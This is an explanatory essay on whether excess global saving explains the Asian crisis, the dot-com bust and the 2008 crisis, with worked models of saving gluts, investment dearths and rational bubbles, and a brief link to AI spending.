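# Excess capital as an explanation of the Asian crisis, the dot-com bust and the 2008 financial crisis, and what it implies for AI spending

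## The claim, and the economics needed to judge it

Supporters of the excess saving view argue that savers around the world have at times tried to save more than firms and homebuilders could profitably use, and that the surplus pushed down returns and poured into one market after another until each collapsed. They apply this explanation to the Asian financial crisis of 1997, the fall of internet and telecoms shares from 2000, and the financial crisis of 2008. The surplus is usually called the global saving glut, a name Bernanke (2005) introduced in *The Global Saving Glut and the U.S. Current Account Deficit*, a speech he gave as a governor of the Federal Reserve (the US central bank). Blakeley (2026), in *The AI money loop*, argues that the boom in artificial intelligence has revived the international imbalances that preceded 2008.

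### The three crashes

In the early and middle 1990s foreign money poured into Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and South Korea. Property and share prices soared in some of these countries, and South Korean industrial groups borrowed heavily to build factories. Thailand abandoned its fixed exchange rate on 2 July 1997, and the panic spread to the other three before the end of the year. Currencies and asset prices plunged, banks failed, and deep recessions followed in 1998. Developing Asia went from borrowing a net $41 billion from the rest of the world in 1996 to lending a net $87 billion in 2000, on Bernanke's figures.

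The American stock market was booming by then. Investors bid up the shares of internet and telecoms companies, many of which had no profits, and telecoms firms laid far more fibre-optic cable than was in use. The Nasdaq, a share index heavy with technology firms, peaked in March 2000 and then fell 77 percent (Baily 2026). Start-ups such as Pets.com folded, several large telecoms companies went bankrupt, and the United States had a mild recession in 2001.

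House prices and homebuilding then climbed in the United States, Britain, Spain and elsewhere through the early 2000s, and banks bundled American mortgages into bonds that they sold around the world. American house prices started falling in 2006, lenders to riskier borrowers began to fail in 2007, and the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September 2008. A worldwide banking panic followed, and then the deepest recession since the 1930s.

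### Five links

The claim that one cause lies behind all three crashes has five links, and each of them could fail on its own.

1. Desired saving exceeds desired investment. Somewhere in the world people, firms or governments want to set aside more income than others want to spend on new capital.
2. Returns fall, because savers compete for too few good projects.
3. The surplus crowds into one market, whichever looks safest or most lucrative at the time.
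4. That market overbuilds or overprices, and collapses.
5. The collapse renews the surplus. It destroys assets in which people were storing wealth, or it frightens firms out of investing, and the money moves on to the next market.

Different writers supply different parts of the claim. Bernanke describes the surplus, the fall in returns, and the flow of money into American shares before 2000 and American houses afterwards. He expected the imbalances to unwind gradually and saw no reason why they should not do so smoothly. Dumas, in *Savings glut* (2006), expected a hard landing with a poor recovery. Caballero, in *On the Macroeconomics of Asset Shortages* (2006), describes bubbles moving from emerging markets to dot-coms, then to real estate and gold. Derman, in *the poverty of history*, gives a shorter version that omits the dot-com boom and that he credits to the economist Paul Krugman.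 In it, the Asian crisis taught Asian countries to run surpluses, and the resulting glut led to the 2008 crisis.

The Asian crisis fits the claim awkwardly. Bernanke treats the crises of the 1990s as a source of the surplus, because they turned Asian borrowers into lenders. Excess capital could also have caused those crises only if an earlier surplus existed. Caballero dates the trouble from the collapse of Japanese asset prices in the early 1990s, which would at least be early enough to precede the Asian crisis.

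### Saving, investment and the current account

Saving is income that people do not consume. A country's saving is what its households and firms set aside, minus the government's deficit. Investment is spending on new capital, such as factories, offices, machines and new houses. Buying a share or an old house does not count, because it only transfers an existing asset to a new owner. A large inflow of money into a market can therefore raise the price of existing assets, lead people to build new ones, or both. The real interest rate is the interest rate minus expected inflation. A lender who receives 5 percent and expects prices to rise by 3 percent earns a real rate of 2 percent.

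Countries can invest more than they save by borrowing abroad. Write Y for a country's income, C for its consumption, I for its investment and CA for its current account, which is what it earns from the rest of the world minus what it pays to the rest of the world. Then

Y = C + I + CA, and therefore CA = (Y − C) − I = S − I,

where S is saving. Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) start from the same identity in the IMF's *Understanding Global Imbalances* (2026). A country with a surplus lends the difference abroad; one with a deficit borrows it. In 2004 the United States saved a little under 14 percent of its GDP and invested more than 19 percent, and the gap was its current account deficit of $666 billion.

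An accounting identity does not show what causes what. Those American figures could mean that foreigners saved too much or that Americans saved too little. Liang and Gallagher (2026) offer a third reading in *Global Imbalances Reconsidered*, in which American imports, which the United States can pay for in its own currency, give exporting countries the income from which they save. On that reading, the saving is partly a result of the deficit.

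For the world as a whole, the current account must be zero, because one country's receipts are another's payments. (The recorded figures were off by $74 billion in 2004 because of errors in the data.) World saving therefore equals world investment every year, even during a saving glut. If households everywhere decide to save an extra $100 billion and no firm wants to build anything more, shops end the month with $100 billion of unsold goods. Statisticians count these as investment in inventories, so saving and investment are still equal. Firms then cut production, incomes fall, and households cannot save as much as they had planned, so saving and investment are equal again at a lower level.

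A "glut" can only refer to what people want to save and invest at a given interest rate, before the market brings the two into balance. Bernanke defines high desired saving this way in a footnote, as a shift in the whole supply schedule. Nobody can observe that shift directly, so the evidence for it has to come from prices, above all the real interest rate.

### An example with two regions

A simple model of the world has two regions, East and West. At a real interest rate of r percent, East wants to save 120 + 20r billion dollars a year and to invest 280 − 20r billion. West wants to save 220 + 20r billion and to invest 380 − 20r billion. A higher rate makes saving more attractive and makes fewer investment projects worthwhile. At 4 percent, East saves and invests $200 billion, West saves and invests $300 billion, and neither lends to the other.

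Now East decides to save 80 more at every interest rate, perhaps because its population is ageing or its government wants a reserve against the next crisis. At 4 percent the world wants to save 580 and invest 500, so lenders who cannot find borrowers accept a lower interest rate. Each one-point fall in the rate lowers desired saving by 40 and raises desired investment by 40, so a fall to 3 percent closes the gap. At that rate East saves 260, invests 220 and lends 40, while West saves 280, invests 320 and borrows 40. West would still save and invest the same amounts as before at any given rate, but the lower rate has given it a deficit, half from lower saving and half from higher investment.

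Other changes of the same size can produce the same deficit:

| What changes | Real interest rate | World saving and investment | East lends to West |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% | 500 | 0 |
| East wants to save 80 more | 3% | 540 | 40 |
| East wants to invest 80 less | 3% | 460 | 40 |
| West wants to invest 80 more | 5% | 540 | 40 |
| West wants to save 80 less | 5% | 460 | 40 |

When East saves more or invests less, low returns at home lead its investors to lend 40 to West. The same 40 flows when West invests more or saves less, because returns there are higher. The flow of lending alone therefore doesn't show which change caused it. A low interest rate suggests that the change was in East, and total world saving, which equals world investment, then distinguishes a saving glut (540) from an investment dearth (460).

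Real figures are messier, but the test still works. Bernanke pointed to a fall in the American ten-year real rate from 4.3 percent in March 2000 to about 1.8 percent in early 2005. That fits a glut of saving, though he also noted that investment had weakened around the world after share prices fell, so weak investment explains part of the drop. The 4.3 percent rate is a problem for the excess saving view, which would predict low rates at the top of the technology boom. *External Sector Report* (Allen, Caruso Bloeck and colleagues, 2026) finds that in the early 2000s saving grew faster than investment while imbalances widened and real rates fell. It finds that imbalances widened again in 2025, but that real rates have risen since 2023, as American budget deficits and technology spending have absorbed more money than the surplus countries supply. Widening imbalances therefore don't prove that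 there is a glut.

Lower rates also raise asset prices even when no one is speculating. A plot of land that earns $10 a year forever is worth $250 at a real interest rate of 4 percent (10 divided by 0.04) and $333, a third more, at 3 percent. If the rate then returns to 4 percent, the land loses a quarter of its value, even though the owner made no mistake.

Nothing crashes in this example. West's extra investment may be sound, and East may collect its interest for decades. To explain a collapse, one must also assume that savers herd into a single market and that they or the builders misjudge what it can earn. Standard economics explains how excess saving leads to low interest rates, and the dispute is mostly about how low rates lead to a collapse.

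### Net and gross flows

The 40 that East lends is a net flow, and net flows can leave out most of the money that moves. The United States borrowed a net $666 billion in 2004, but Americans also sent $818 billion abroad, so Bernanke put the country's gross financing needs at more than $1.4 trillion.

Suppose a German bank borrows $100 million from American savers and spends it on American mortgage bonds. Money crosses the Atlantic in both directions, Germany's current account does not change, and no German has saved anything. American housing has still received $100 million through a foreign lender. Current accounts are therefore a poor guide to who financed a boom, and a country can have a credit boom with no net inflow of capital. The excess saving view concerns net flows, while several rival explanations rest on gross flows.

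### Bubbles, overinvestment and crises

The word "crash" can refer to three things that don't always occur together. In a bubble, buyers pay more for an asset than its expected income is worth because they hope to resell it for more. Overinvestment means building more capacity than its eventual earnings can pay for. A financial crisis is a breakdown of lending in which banks or governments cannot pay their debts and credit becomes scarce even for sound borrowers.

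The gold bubble that burst in 1980 was followed by neither a great surplus of mines nor a banking collapse, though speculators lost money. Gold yields no income, so a buyer's return depends entirely on what the next buyer pays. The price reached about $850 an ounce in January 1980 and was under $500 by the middle of March. Caballero argues that if bubbles have to occur, gold and land are better places for them than industry, because bubbles there use up fewer real resources.

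China's makers of solar panels, electric vehicles and batteries show overinvestment without either of the others. According to Allen and colleagues, the Chinese authorities complain of ruinous price competition in these industries and blame it on overbuilding and too little demand. The problem is spare capacity and thin profits, regardless of what investors paid for the shares.

Argentina had a crisis with no boom before it. The economy went into recession in 1998, and in December 2001 the government froze bank deposits and defaulted on its debt. A month later it gave up the peso's fixed rate of one to the dollar.

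The dot-com collapse combined a bubble with overinvestment but did not cause a banking crisis. The 2008 crisis involved all three. Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, in a 2009 history of financial crises cited in an Arab News column, stress that bubbles threaten the wider economy mainly when they are financed with borrowed money and banks take the losses. A surplus of saving might well explain high prices without explaining why the buyers borrowed or why the losses fell on banks.

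### The rival explanations

Hyun Song Shin, an economist, describes a "banking glut", in which banks expand their lending across borders without any surplus of saving behind the loans. Other economists blame monetary policy, especially the Federal Reserve's choice to keep short-term interest rates too low after 2001. Others blame supervisors for letting banks and other lenders take risks with too little capital to absorb the losses. A simpler view is that investors overestimate how quickly a new technology will pay off, and would do so at almost any interest rate. In the model of *Asset Price Booms and Macroeconomic Policy* (2020), lenders feed booms because they cannot judge how risky each borrower is, whether the asset is a new technology or a house. Liang and Gallagher trace the imbalances to the international monetary system and the dollar's central place in it. Nersisyan and Wray (2026),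 in *Plutonomy—the AI Edition—and the Coming Crisis*, attribute a run of American bubbles to inequality, low interest rates and professional money managers' appetite for assets to trade. Their view is close to the excess saving view but places the cause inside the United States.

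## Why saving might outrun productive investment

The United States borrowed record sums from the rest of the world in the early 2000s, and economists disagreed about why. Eichengreen (2006), in *The Blind Men and the Elephant*, sorted the explanations by whether American saving, American investment, or saving and investment elsewhere had changed first. Some economists attributed the borrowing to Americans saving too little. Others thought that the "new economy" of the 1990s had made the United States an unusually good place to invest. The excess saving view attributes the borrowing to people abroad who wanted to save more or invest less, although some of its later supporters find the surplus inside the rich countries.

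### Developing countries turn into lenders

Bernanke started from a reversal in who lends to whom. Developing countries borrowed a net $90 billion from the rest of the world in 1996 and lent a net $326 billion in 2004. That swing was about three-quarters as large as the $546 billion rise in the American deficit over the same years. His table gives these current account balances, in billions of dollars:

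| | 1996 | 2000 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −120 | −413 | −666 |
| Japan | 66 | 120 | 172 |
| Euro area | 79 | −72 | 53 |
| All developing countries | −90 | 131 | 326 |
| Developing Asia | −41 | 87 | 180 |
| Latin America | −39 | −48 | 9 |
| Middle East and Africa | 1 | 75 | 116 |
| Eastern Europe and former Soviet Union | −14 | 17 | 12 |

(The four developing regions do not add up exactly to the total.)

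Bernanke gave most weight to the financial crises that hit Mexico in 1994, East Asia in 1997–98, Russia in 1998, Brazil in 1999 and Argentina in 2002. Foreign lenders had fled, and governments wanted protection in case they fled again. A government could build up reserves by selling bonds to its own citizens and using the proceeds to buy dollars, which it put into US Treasury bonds. This lent the US government savings that might have paid for local factories.

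Buying dollars also holds down the value of the home currency, which helps exporters and makes imports more expensive. Governments that relied on exports for growth therefore had a reason to keep buying after they had all the reserves they needed as insurance. Oil exporters also built up surpluses, because rising crude prices brought in revenue faster than they could spend it. The Reserve Bank of Australia puts the swing towards surplus between 1997 and 2004 at $155 billion for the Middle East and Russia, $136 billion for Asia outside China and Japan, and only $35 billion for China.

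The crises explain the late 1990s better than they explain what followed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Bernanke's global savings glut* points out that Asian reserves surged in 2002 and then grew faster each year. China added the most, though it had escaped the worst of the crisis and owed little abroad. Much of China's reserves came from foreign capital inflows rather than Chinese saving. In 2005 China was heading for a current account surplus of perhaps $150 billion and capital inflows of perhaps $200 billion, so its central bank could have ended up buying $350 billion of foreign assets, more than half of it funded by those inflows.

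Chinese saving rose steeply, from about 40 percent of GDP in the 1990s to nearly 50 percent in 2004, according to the IMF (2005). Company profits jumped, and households kept saving about a quarter of their disposable income, partly because state firms no longer guaranteed housing, health care and pensions, and partly because few families could borrow to buy a home or a car. But investment rose almost as much as saving, so China lent little abroad until 2004. Its surplus then grew from 3.6 percent of GDP in 2004 to 9.4 percent in 2006, according to *Global Imbalances*, a 2007 speech by Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve. China therefore accounts for little of the excess saving before 2004 but a great deal of it afterwards.

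Bernanke's remaining cause, ageing in the rich countries, is the weakest. People in their forties and fifties save for retirement, and a country with a shrinking workforce needs fewer new factories. The United Nations projected that by 2030 Japan would have 57 people aged 65 or older for every 100 aged 20 to 64, and the euro area 46. But retired people spend their savings. The IMF estimated that each one-point rise in the ratio of old people to workers eventually lowers saving in industrial countries by about 1.5 percent of GDP. Japanese household saving was already falling, and Bernanke conceded that ageing explained little of the recent increase in desired saving.

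### The investment dearth

A country can also become a lender by cutting its investment. Labonte (2005), in *Is the U.S. Trade Deficit Caused by a Global Saving Glut?*, a report for the US Congress, split the changes between 1997 and 2004 into saving and investment. The figures are percentage points of each region's own GDP:

| | Investment | Saving | Current account |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Asia outside China and Japan | −10.2 | −1.3 | +8.9 |
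| Oil producers | −3.5 | +1.4 | +4.9 |
| Other emerging markets | −1.3 | +2.7 | +4.0 |
| Japan | −4.7 | −3.2 | +1.4 |
| China | +7.6 | +7.9 | +0.4 |
| Other industrial countries | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Euro area | +0.1 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| United States | −0.2 | −4.7 | −4.5 |

East Asia outside China had the largest swing towards surplus relative to its income. The whole swing came from a collapse in investment, as the region was saving slightly less than before. Bernanke acknowledged in 2007 that lower investment accounted for most of the $150 billion swing in developing Asia outside China.

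Asian firms came out of the crisis with too much debt. Their stock market value had fallen far below the cost of replacing their buildings and machines, so they had little reason to build more and used their earnings to repay lenders. The IMF found that corporate investment in emerging Asia outside China halved, relative to the capital stock, between 1993–96 and 1997–2003.

Some of this low investment was a correction. IMF economists estimated how much capital each country would need in the long run and compared that with what it had. By their estimate, Malaysia had built too much and still had more capital than it needed in 2004, so its low investment was reducing an excess of buildings and machines. Indonesia, the Philippines and Thailand had less capital than they needed and were still investing too little. This seems to have been due more to damaged banks and cautious firms than to a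 shortage of useful things to build.

Investment was weak beyond Asia too. An IMF statistical model, fitted to 46 countries, predicted that investment in the industrial countries would rise after 1997, mainly because capital had become cheaper. Instead, investment fell in Japan and in the largest euro economies. Rajan (2005), then the IMF's chief economist, concluded in *Too much saving, too little investment* that the world was investing too little.

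Investment fell partly because computers and other equipment became much cheaper, so firms could buy the same machines with a smaller share of GDP. The IMF found that investment in industrial countries fell less in volume than in money terms. Lower spending on equipment still leaves savings without a borrower, even if firms get the same equipment as before.

Low returns to shareholders in emerging markets help to explain why money did not flow to poor countries, where capital is scarce, and why savers in Asia and elsewhere preferred American assets. In the national accounts, capital earned 13.3 percent a year in emerging markets over the decade to 2003, against 7.8 percent in the Group of Seven (G-7) large industrial economies. But investors cannot buy a share of a whole economy, so the IMF calculated what they would have earned by buying all the listed non-financial companies in 1994 and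 selling them in 2003. They would have lost 4.7 percent a year in emerging markets and gained 2.4 percent a year in the G-7, with a gain of 8.6 percent in the United States. The decade includes the crises, which makes the comparison unfavorable to emerging markets.

### Companies and the rich

Companies usually borrow from households to invest, but in the early 2000s companies in rich countries became net lenders. The IMF's *Awash with Cash* (2006) put the excess saving of G-7 companies (the profits they kept, minus their capital spending) at $1.3 trillion over 2003 and 2004. That was more than twice the combined current account surpluses of developing countries in those years.

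Net lending by non-financial companies in the G-7 rose by 3 percent of GDP between 2000 and 2004. Lower capital spending accounted for 2.2 points of the rise and higher retained profits for 0.8. Many of these companies had borrowed heavily during the share boom of the late 1990s and were paying off debt or building up cash.

Corporate saving did rise over a longer period. It grew by nearly 5 percent of world GDP between 1980 and 2013, according to a study by Peter Chen, Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman that the NBER summarises in *The Global Rise of Corporate Saving* (2017). Wages took a smaller share of what companies produced, profits rose, and dividends did not keep up. But household saving fell by nearly 6 percent of world GDP over the same period, so total private saving did not rise. One reason may be that shareholders feel richer and spend more when their companies hoard cash.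 The IMF cites an American estimate that each extra dollar of corporate saving adds only 25 to 50 cents to total private saving.

The other possible source of excess saving within rich countries is the rich. In *The Saving Glut of the Rich*, Mian, Straub and Sufi (2020) estimated how much the top 1 percent of Americans save, which no survey measures well. One method subtracts estimated consumption from after-tax income. The other tracks the growth of wealth and excludes gains from rising asset prices, so a family whose house doubles in value does not count as having saved. By either method, the top 1 percent's annual saving was higher after 2000 than in the 1960s and 1970s by roughly 3 percent of national income. The first method assumes that the very rich spent the same share of their income throughout. If that share fell as they grew richer, they saved even more than estimated. The second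 method does not need this assumption, so the agreement between the two is reassuring.

Mian and colleagues find that the increase in saving by the rich was 60 to 75 percent as large as foreign lending to the United States. The extra saving did not pay for new capital. Net investment in the United States fell from 11.4 percent of national income in 1963–82 to 9.1 percent in 1998–2007, while the bottom 90 percent stopped saving and borrowed more. Mian and colleagues trace bank deposits, money market funds and mortgage bonds back to their final owners and estimate that the top 1 percent financed about 30 percent of the rise in the net debts of the bottom 90 percent between 1982 and 2007. In their latest version, revised in February 2026, they add that the same savers financed much of the growth in federal debt after 2008.

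Interest rates fell while households borrowed more, which suggests that the supply of loans grew. Stagnant wages might also have led households to borrow, but higher demand alone would have pushed rates up.

Saving by companies and saving by the rich are largely the same money, so adding them together would count that money twice. Bauluz, Novokmet and Schularick (2022) found that in the United States, Europe and China, rising corporate saving was the main source of the extra saving by the richest 10 percent, who own most of the companies.

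### Overcapacity and underconsumption

The idea that capital can run out of outlets is much older than Bernanke's speech. In *Imperialism* (1902), the English economist J. A. Hobson argued that the rich received more income than they could spend, while workers received too little to buy what industry could make. He argued that the rich therefore invested their savings abroad and used governments to protect those investments. Hobson was a liberal who proposed higher wages and taxes on surplus wealth, though Lenin later borrowed from him. His explanation is known as underconsumptionist, and Mian and colleagues name him among their forerunners.

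The Marxist historian Robert Brenner argues in *The Boom and the Bubble* (2002) that manufacturers in Germany and Japan, and later elsewhere in East Asia, added to world capacity as they competed with American firms from the 1960s onwards. The older firms had already paid for their plants, so they stayed in business at lower profits. In Brenner's account, prices and profit rates then fell across manufacturing, firms had less reason to invest, and cheap credit went into shares and property. The geographer David Harvey makes a more general argument in *The Enigma of Capital* (2010). He argues that capitalists must reinvest their profits to keep up with rivals, so each round of growth leaves a larger surplus to invest, which they can place for a while in new territories, city building or finance.

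Hobson attributes surplus capital to owners earning more than they can spend, while Brenner attributes it to new factories earning too little. The profit figures mostly support Hobson. Chen, Karabarbounis and Neiman found that profits rose as the wage share fell, and the after-tax profits of G-7 companies rose by 1.6 percent of GDP between 2000 and 2004. But most of the G-7 gain came from lower taxes and interest payments. Operating profits rose by only 0.4 percent of GDP and remained below their mid-1990s level, which gives Brenner some support. However, Rachel and Smith (2017), in *Are Low Real Interest Rates Here to Stay?*, note that the return on capital has fallen less since the 1980s than the return on safe government bonds. General overcapacity should have reduced the return on capital at least as much. Harvey's version is the hardest to test, because almost any boom in property or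 finance can count as a sign of surplus capital.

### Telling a glut from a dearth

All of these explanations predict low interest rates, so they have to be distinguished by the amount of world saving and investment, which rises in a saving glut and falls in an investment dearth.

The fall in real interest rates is well established, though it was smaller than the drop from 4.3 to 1.8 percent in Bernanke's American figures suggests. Those figures come from inflation-linked bonds, which Washington began to issue only in 1997. King and Low (2014), in *Measuring the "World" Real Interest Rate*, warn that American yields were inflated for the first few years because investors demanded a premium for bonds that were hard to resell. Part of the drop was that premium fading. But yields fell similarly in other countries. Between 1996 and 2004 the real yield on inflation-linked bonds went from 3.6 percent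 to just under 2 percent in Britain and from 4.6 to 2.3 percent in Canada.

Labonte objects that real interest rates in 2004 were not unusually low, since they were lower in the 1960s and 1970s. But he calculates real rates by subtracting actual inflation, which in the 1970s was higher than lenders expected, so his figures for that decade understate the real rates lenders expected to earn. He acknowledges this weakness and adds that capital crossed borders less freely in those decades.

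World saving fell in the early 2000s, whereas a saving glut would have raised it. The IMF found that world saving and investment sank in 2002 to their lowest shares of GDP since its figures began in 1970, then recovered modestly over the next two years. Labonte found that world saving in 2004 was still lower than in any year from 1970 to 2000. There was no glut outside the United States either, as saving in the rest of the world had stayed between 24 and 25 percent of GDP since 1990. When interest rates and saving fall together, it indicates a shortage of investment, which is a better description of 2000 to 2002 than a saving glut.

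Another IMF result strengthens the objection. In the IMF's model of 46 countries, the estimated effect of interest rates on saving was not significant. Suppose saving does not respond to interest rates at all in the two-region example, where world saving and investment start at $500 billion. If East then saves $80 billion more, nobody else saves less, and world saving rises by the full $80 billion. In that case, a large glut should have been obvious in the world totals. Bernanke's answer is that American saving fell because foreign money raised share and house prices, which made Americans feel richer. That could hide a glut, but the explanation depends heavily on asset prices.

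A better reply, from Rachel and Smith, is that desired saving and desired investment both shifted. In the two-region example, suppose East wants to save 80 more and invest 80 less at every interest rate. The rate then falls from 4 percent to 2 percent, twice as far as with either change alone, and the world still saves and invests 500. So total saving can stay flat despite a large rise in desired saving, provided that desired investment falls by about as much. But the flat total can't confirm that this happened, so each shift needs separate evidence, such as ageing, inequality or the price of machines.

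Bernanke met the objection differently in 2007 by defining the glut as a rise in desired saving minus desired investment in emerging and oil-producing countries. On that definition, the collapse of investment in Thailand or Korea counts as part of the glut. This makes his claim much easier to defend, but it removes the distinction between excess saving and weak investment. The distinction matters for policy because persuading people to consume would address excess saving, but weak investment requires repairing banks and companies.

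Mian and colleagues argue that national totals can also hide a saving glut within a country. American saving fell by 4.7 percent of GDP between 1997 and 2004 even though the top 1 percent were saving more. Labonte attributes two-thirds of the fall to public saving. The IMF's estimate is a little over one-third, because its model assumes that households offset part of any change in the budget. Either figure weakens the claim that foreign saving caused the current account deficit to widen, though Bernanke reasonably pointed out that it did so even while the federal budget was in surplus from 1998 to 2001.

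Emerging-market surpluses more than doubled between 2004 and 2006, from $297 billion to $643 billion, and this time nearly all of the increase came from higher saving. On the saving side, these years best fit the name "saving glut". Yet the American ten-year real rate rose from an average of 1.85 percent in 2004 to 2.3 percent in 2006, and was about 2.4 percent in the late summer of 2007. Bernanke attributed the rise to demand for investment in the industrial countries growing even faster than the supply of savings. That is plausible, since investment rates there did rise, but it means that excess saving no longer determined whether interest rates rose or fell in the last years before the 2008 crisis.

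Rachel and Smith attribute about 4 percentage points of the 4.5-point fall in world real interest rates between the 1980s and about 2015 to specific causes. Ageing and other population changes account for 0.9 of a point, inequality within countries for 0.45, and emerging-market governments' saving after the Asian crisis for 0.25. On the investment side, cheaper capital goods account for 0.5, weaker public investment for 0.2, and a wider gap between safe interest rates and the return on capital for 0.7. Slower expected growth, mostly since 2008, accounts for 1 point. The reserve building at the centre of Bernanke's 2005 speech is therefore one of the smallest contributions, though these estimates cover a much longer period than his speech did and depend heavily on assumptions about how strongly saving and investment respond to interest rates.

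## How a shortage of assets can produce bubbles that move from market to market

Weak investment and high desired saving can explain low interest rates, but they don't explain why money would pile into one market and, after it collapses, into another. Caballero gave the fullest answer, arguing that the world is short of assets in which people can store wealth and that bubbles fill part of the gap. He offered this as a sketch and admitted that many of his conjectures rested on patchy academic work.

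### Why output does not create enough assets

A factory that earns $10 million a year gives other savers a place to invest only if its owner can sell them a claim on those earnings, such as a share or a bond, and they trust that they will be paid. In many emerging markets they have reason to doubt it, because bankruptcy law is weak, the economy is volatile and the government may seize property. Such a country can grow fast, and its people can want to save more each year, while it produces few assets they trust. Caballero put the United States at the other extreme, with good growth and an unmatched ability to produce sound assets that are easy to resell.

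An asset shortage is therefore different from an investment dearth, because it can arise where profitable projects are plentiful but nobody can sell reliable claims on them. This is also why he thought China's purchases of American bonds mattered less than critics supposed. Chinese savers would have bought foreign assets themselves if the law had let them, but it did not, so the government bought them on their behalf.

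### How the gap closes

Suppose that savers want to hold $500 billion of assets, but everything on sale is worth $400 billion. Lower interest rates can raise the value of existing assets, bubbles can add more, or consumer prices can fall, which makes money and government bonds worth more in real terms. Caballero thought falling prices were too weak to repair a crash. The fall in American shares after 2000 was about twice the value of all US government money and bonds in private hands. If these adjustments are too small, people spend less and the economy slumps.

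In an emerging market, local factories may earn high returns, but savers who cannot get a safe claim on them send their money abroad and accept a low return there. If enough of them bring the money home and buy the same local asset, its price rises fast enough to beat the return on foreign bonds, and buying it is worthwhile as long as others keep buying. Caballero expected these bubbles to start in land, because land ownership is usually the clearest property right. Shares in the country's best-known companies follow, and then foreigners join in. The boom also helps local firms raise money. But it lasts only while investors stay, and they can always switch to foreign assets, so a change of mood can make them leave quickly.

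He read the Asian crisis and the other emerging-market crises of the late 1990s as the end of one such episode. Money rushed to the United States, safe interest rates fell, and he thought it reasonable to conjecture that this caused some of the dot-com bubble. The world as a whole has no outside market to which savers can flee, so if they still want to hold the same amount of wealth after a crash, they have to find another asset to hold it in. He concluded that demand determines the total value of the world's bubbles but that nothing determines where they form. A central bank that bursts one bubble would cause a crash and only move the bubble elsewhere. He preferred that governments spread speculation over many assets and guarantee some of them.

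### When a bubble can last

*Asset Bubbles and Overlapping Generations* (Tirole, 1985) sets out the underlying model. People live for two periods, working and saving part of their wages when young and spending the savings when old. They can put their savings into productive capital, which earns an interest rate r, or into a piece of paper that never pays any income. The young buy the paper from the old only because they expect to sell it to the next generation.

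Since the paper pays no dividend, its price must rise at the rate r, or buyers would choose capital instead. The savings of the young grow at the economy's growth rate, g, so the bubble's size relative to those savings changes by a factor of (1 + r)/(1 + g) each period. If r is above g, the bubble would eventually cost more than all the young have saved. The generation that could not resell it would refuse to buy, so each earlier generation would refuse too, and the bubble never starts. If r is below g, the bubble can last forever.

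A bubble also raises r, because it diverts savings from capital, and scarcer capital earns a higher return. The condition therefore applies to the interest rate there would be without the bubble. The largest bubble the economy can support raises r until it equals g.

### A worked example

Suppose each period lasts about thirty years and output grows by 50 percent per period, or roughly 1.4 percent a year. Workers receive 75 percent of output and the owners of capital receive 25 percent. The young save half their wages, which is 37.5 percent of output. Capital wears out after one period.

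Without a bubble, the young put 37.5 out of every 100 of output into capital. Next period, output is 150, and capital earns a quarter of it, or 37.5. Savers get back only what they put in, so their return is zero while the economy grows 50 percent. A bubble is possible because the return is below the growth rate. If the young instead put 12.5 into a bubble and 25 into capital, the capital still earns 37.5, a return of 50 percent, which equals the growth rate.

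The table shows an economy that starts with such a bubble, in shares of a company that will never pay a dividend. In period 3 the young lose faith in the shares and instead buy barren land, which some of the old already owned and which had been worthless.

| Period | Output | Savings of the young | Put into capital | Put into shares | Put into plots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | 120 | 80 | 40 | 0 |
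| 2 | 480 | 180 | 120 | 60 | 0 |
| 3 | 720 | 270 | 180 | 0 | 90 |
| 4 | 1,080 | 405 | 270 | 0 | 135 |

The shares were expected to sell for 90 in period 3 but sell for nothing. Old people who, like everyone else, split their savings between capital and shares lose a third of the income they expected, and whoever owned the plots gains 90. Output, wages, investment and the interest rate do not change. The total bubble remains 12.5 percent of output after the crash.

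If nobody buys the plots, the young put all 270 into capital in period 3. Assuming that the shares of labour and capital stay fixed, output in period 4 rises to 1,195 instead of 1,080, but the return on savings drops from 50 percent to about 11 percent. It falls to under 3 percent a period later and then towards zero. People in this economy are better off with the bubble. Without it, output is 14 percent higher in the long run, but people consume about 5 percent less because so much output goes into replacing capital.

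The example also exposes a weakness in the claim that demand fixes the total. If the bubble in period 1 is 20 instead of 40, the return is 27 percent while output grows by 59 percent, so the bubble is smaller relative to output in period 2 and eventually becomes negligible. Any starting value between zero and 40 is possible, and Tirole's model gives only the maximum.

Caballero gets a definite total by adding an assumption about dividends. In the appendix to his paper, people spend a fixed fraction θ of their wealth W each year and consume all output y, so W must equal y/θ. Wealth consists of F, the value of future dividends, and B, the bubble. The dividends f on today's assets grow more slowly than the economy, by ρ a year. The interest rate cannot fall below g, because total wealth grows at g and pays dividends as well. F is therefore less than f/ρ, and

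B > y/θ − f/ρ.

Suppose output is 100, spending is 25 percent of wealth, dividends are 10 and ρ is 4 percent. Wealth must then be 400, but dividends can justify at most 250, so there must be a bubble of at least 150. If ρ is instead 2.5 percent, dividends could justify as much as 400, and the formula no longer requires a bubble. Nobody can measure ρ precisely enough to tell these cases apart.

Dividends on existing assets plausibly grow more slowly than the economy, because much future income will come from things that nobody can yet sell. Tirole gives the examples of a painting by an artist of the next century and a patent on a future invention. Land is a harder case. If rents on existing land kept pace with the economy forever, an interest rate below the economy's growth rate would make land infinitely valuable. The rate therefore could not stay that low, and there would be no room for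 a bubble. Hirano and Toda (2026), in *Land, G versus R, and Infinite Debt Rollover*, show that this conclusion depends on all parts of the economy growing in balance. When growth is uneven, a bubble in land can be unavoidable, even in an economy that has not built too much capital.

Other claims that a bubble must exist have needed correction. Tirole argued that bubbles are unavoidable if the interest rate without them would be lower than the growth rate of dividends, and dividends grow more slowly than the economy. Pham and Toda (2025), in *Comment on 'Asset Bubbles and Overlapping Generations'*, found a counterexample in which the economy starts with little capital and an asset that pays large dividends. The young spend so much on the asset that capital shrinks towards zero, the interest rate soars and no bubble appears. Tirole's claim holds if the economy starts with enough capital and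 dividends are small. The model in Caballero's appendix has no capital, so the counterexample does not directly apply to his result, but his result also doesn't cover what happens to investment.

### Whether rich countries have too much capital

In the example without a bubble, capital earns 25 percent of output, while investment uses 37.5 percent. Economists call such an economy dynamically inefficient: it has so much capital that people could consume more, now and later, by investing less. *Assessing Dynamic Efficiency* (Abel, Mankiw and colleagues, 1989) gives a test for this that works under uncertainty. The economy is efficient if capital income always exceeds investment, and inefficient if investment always exceeds capital income.

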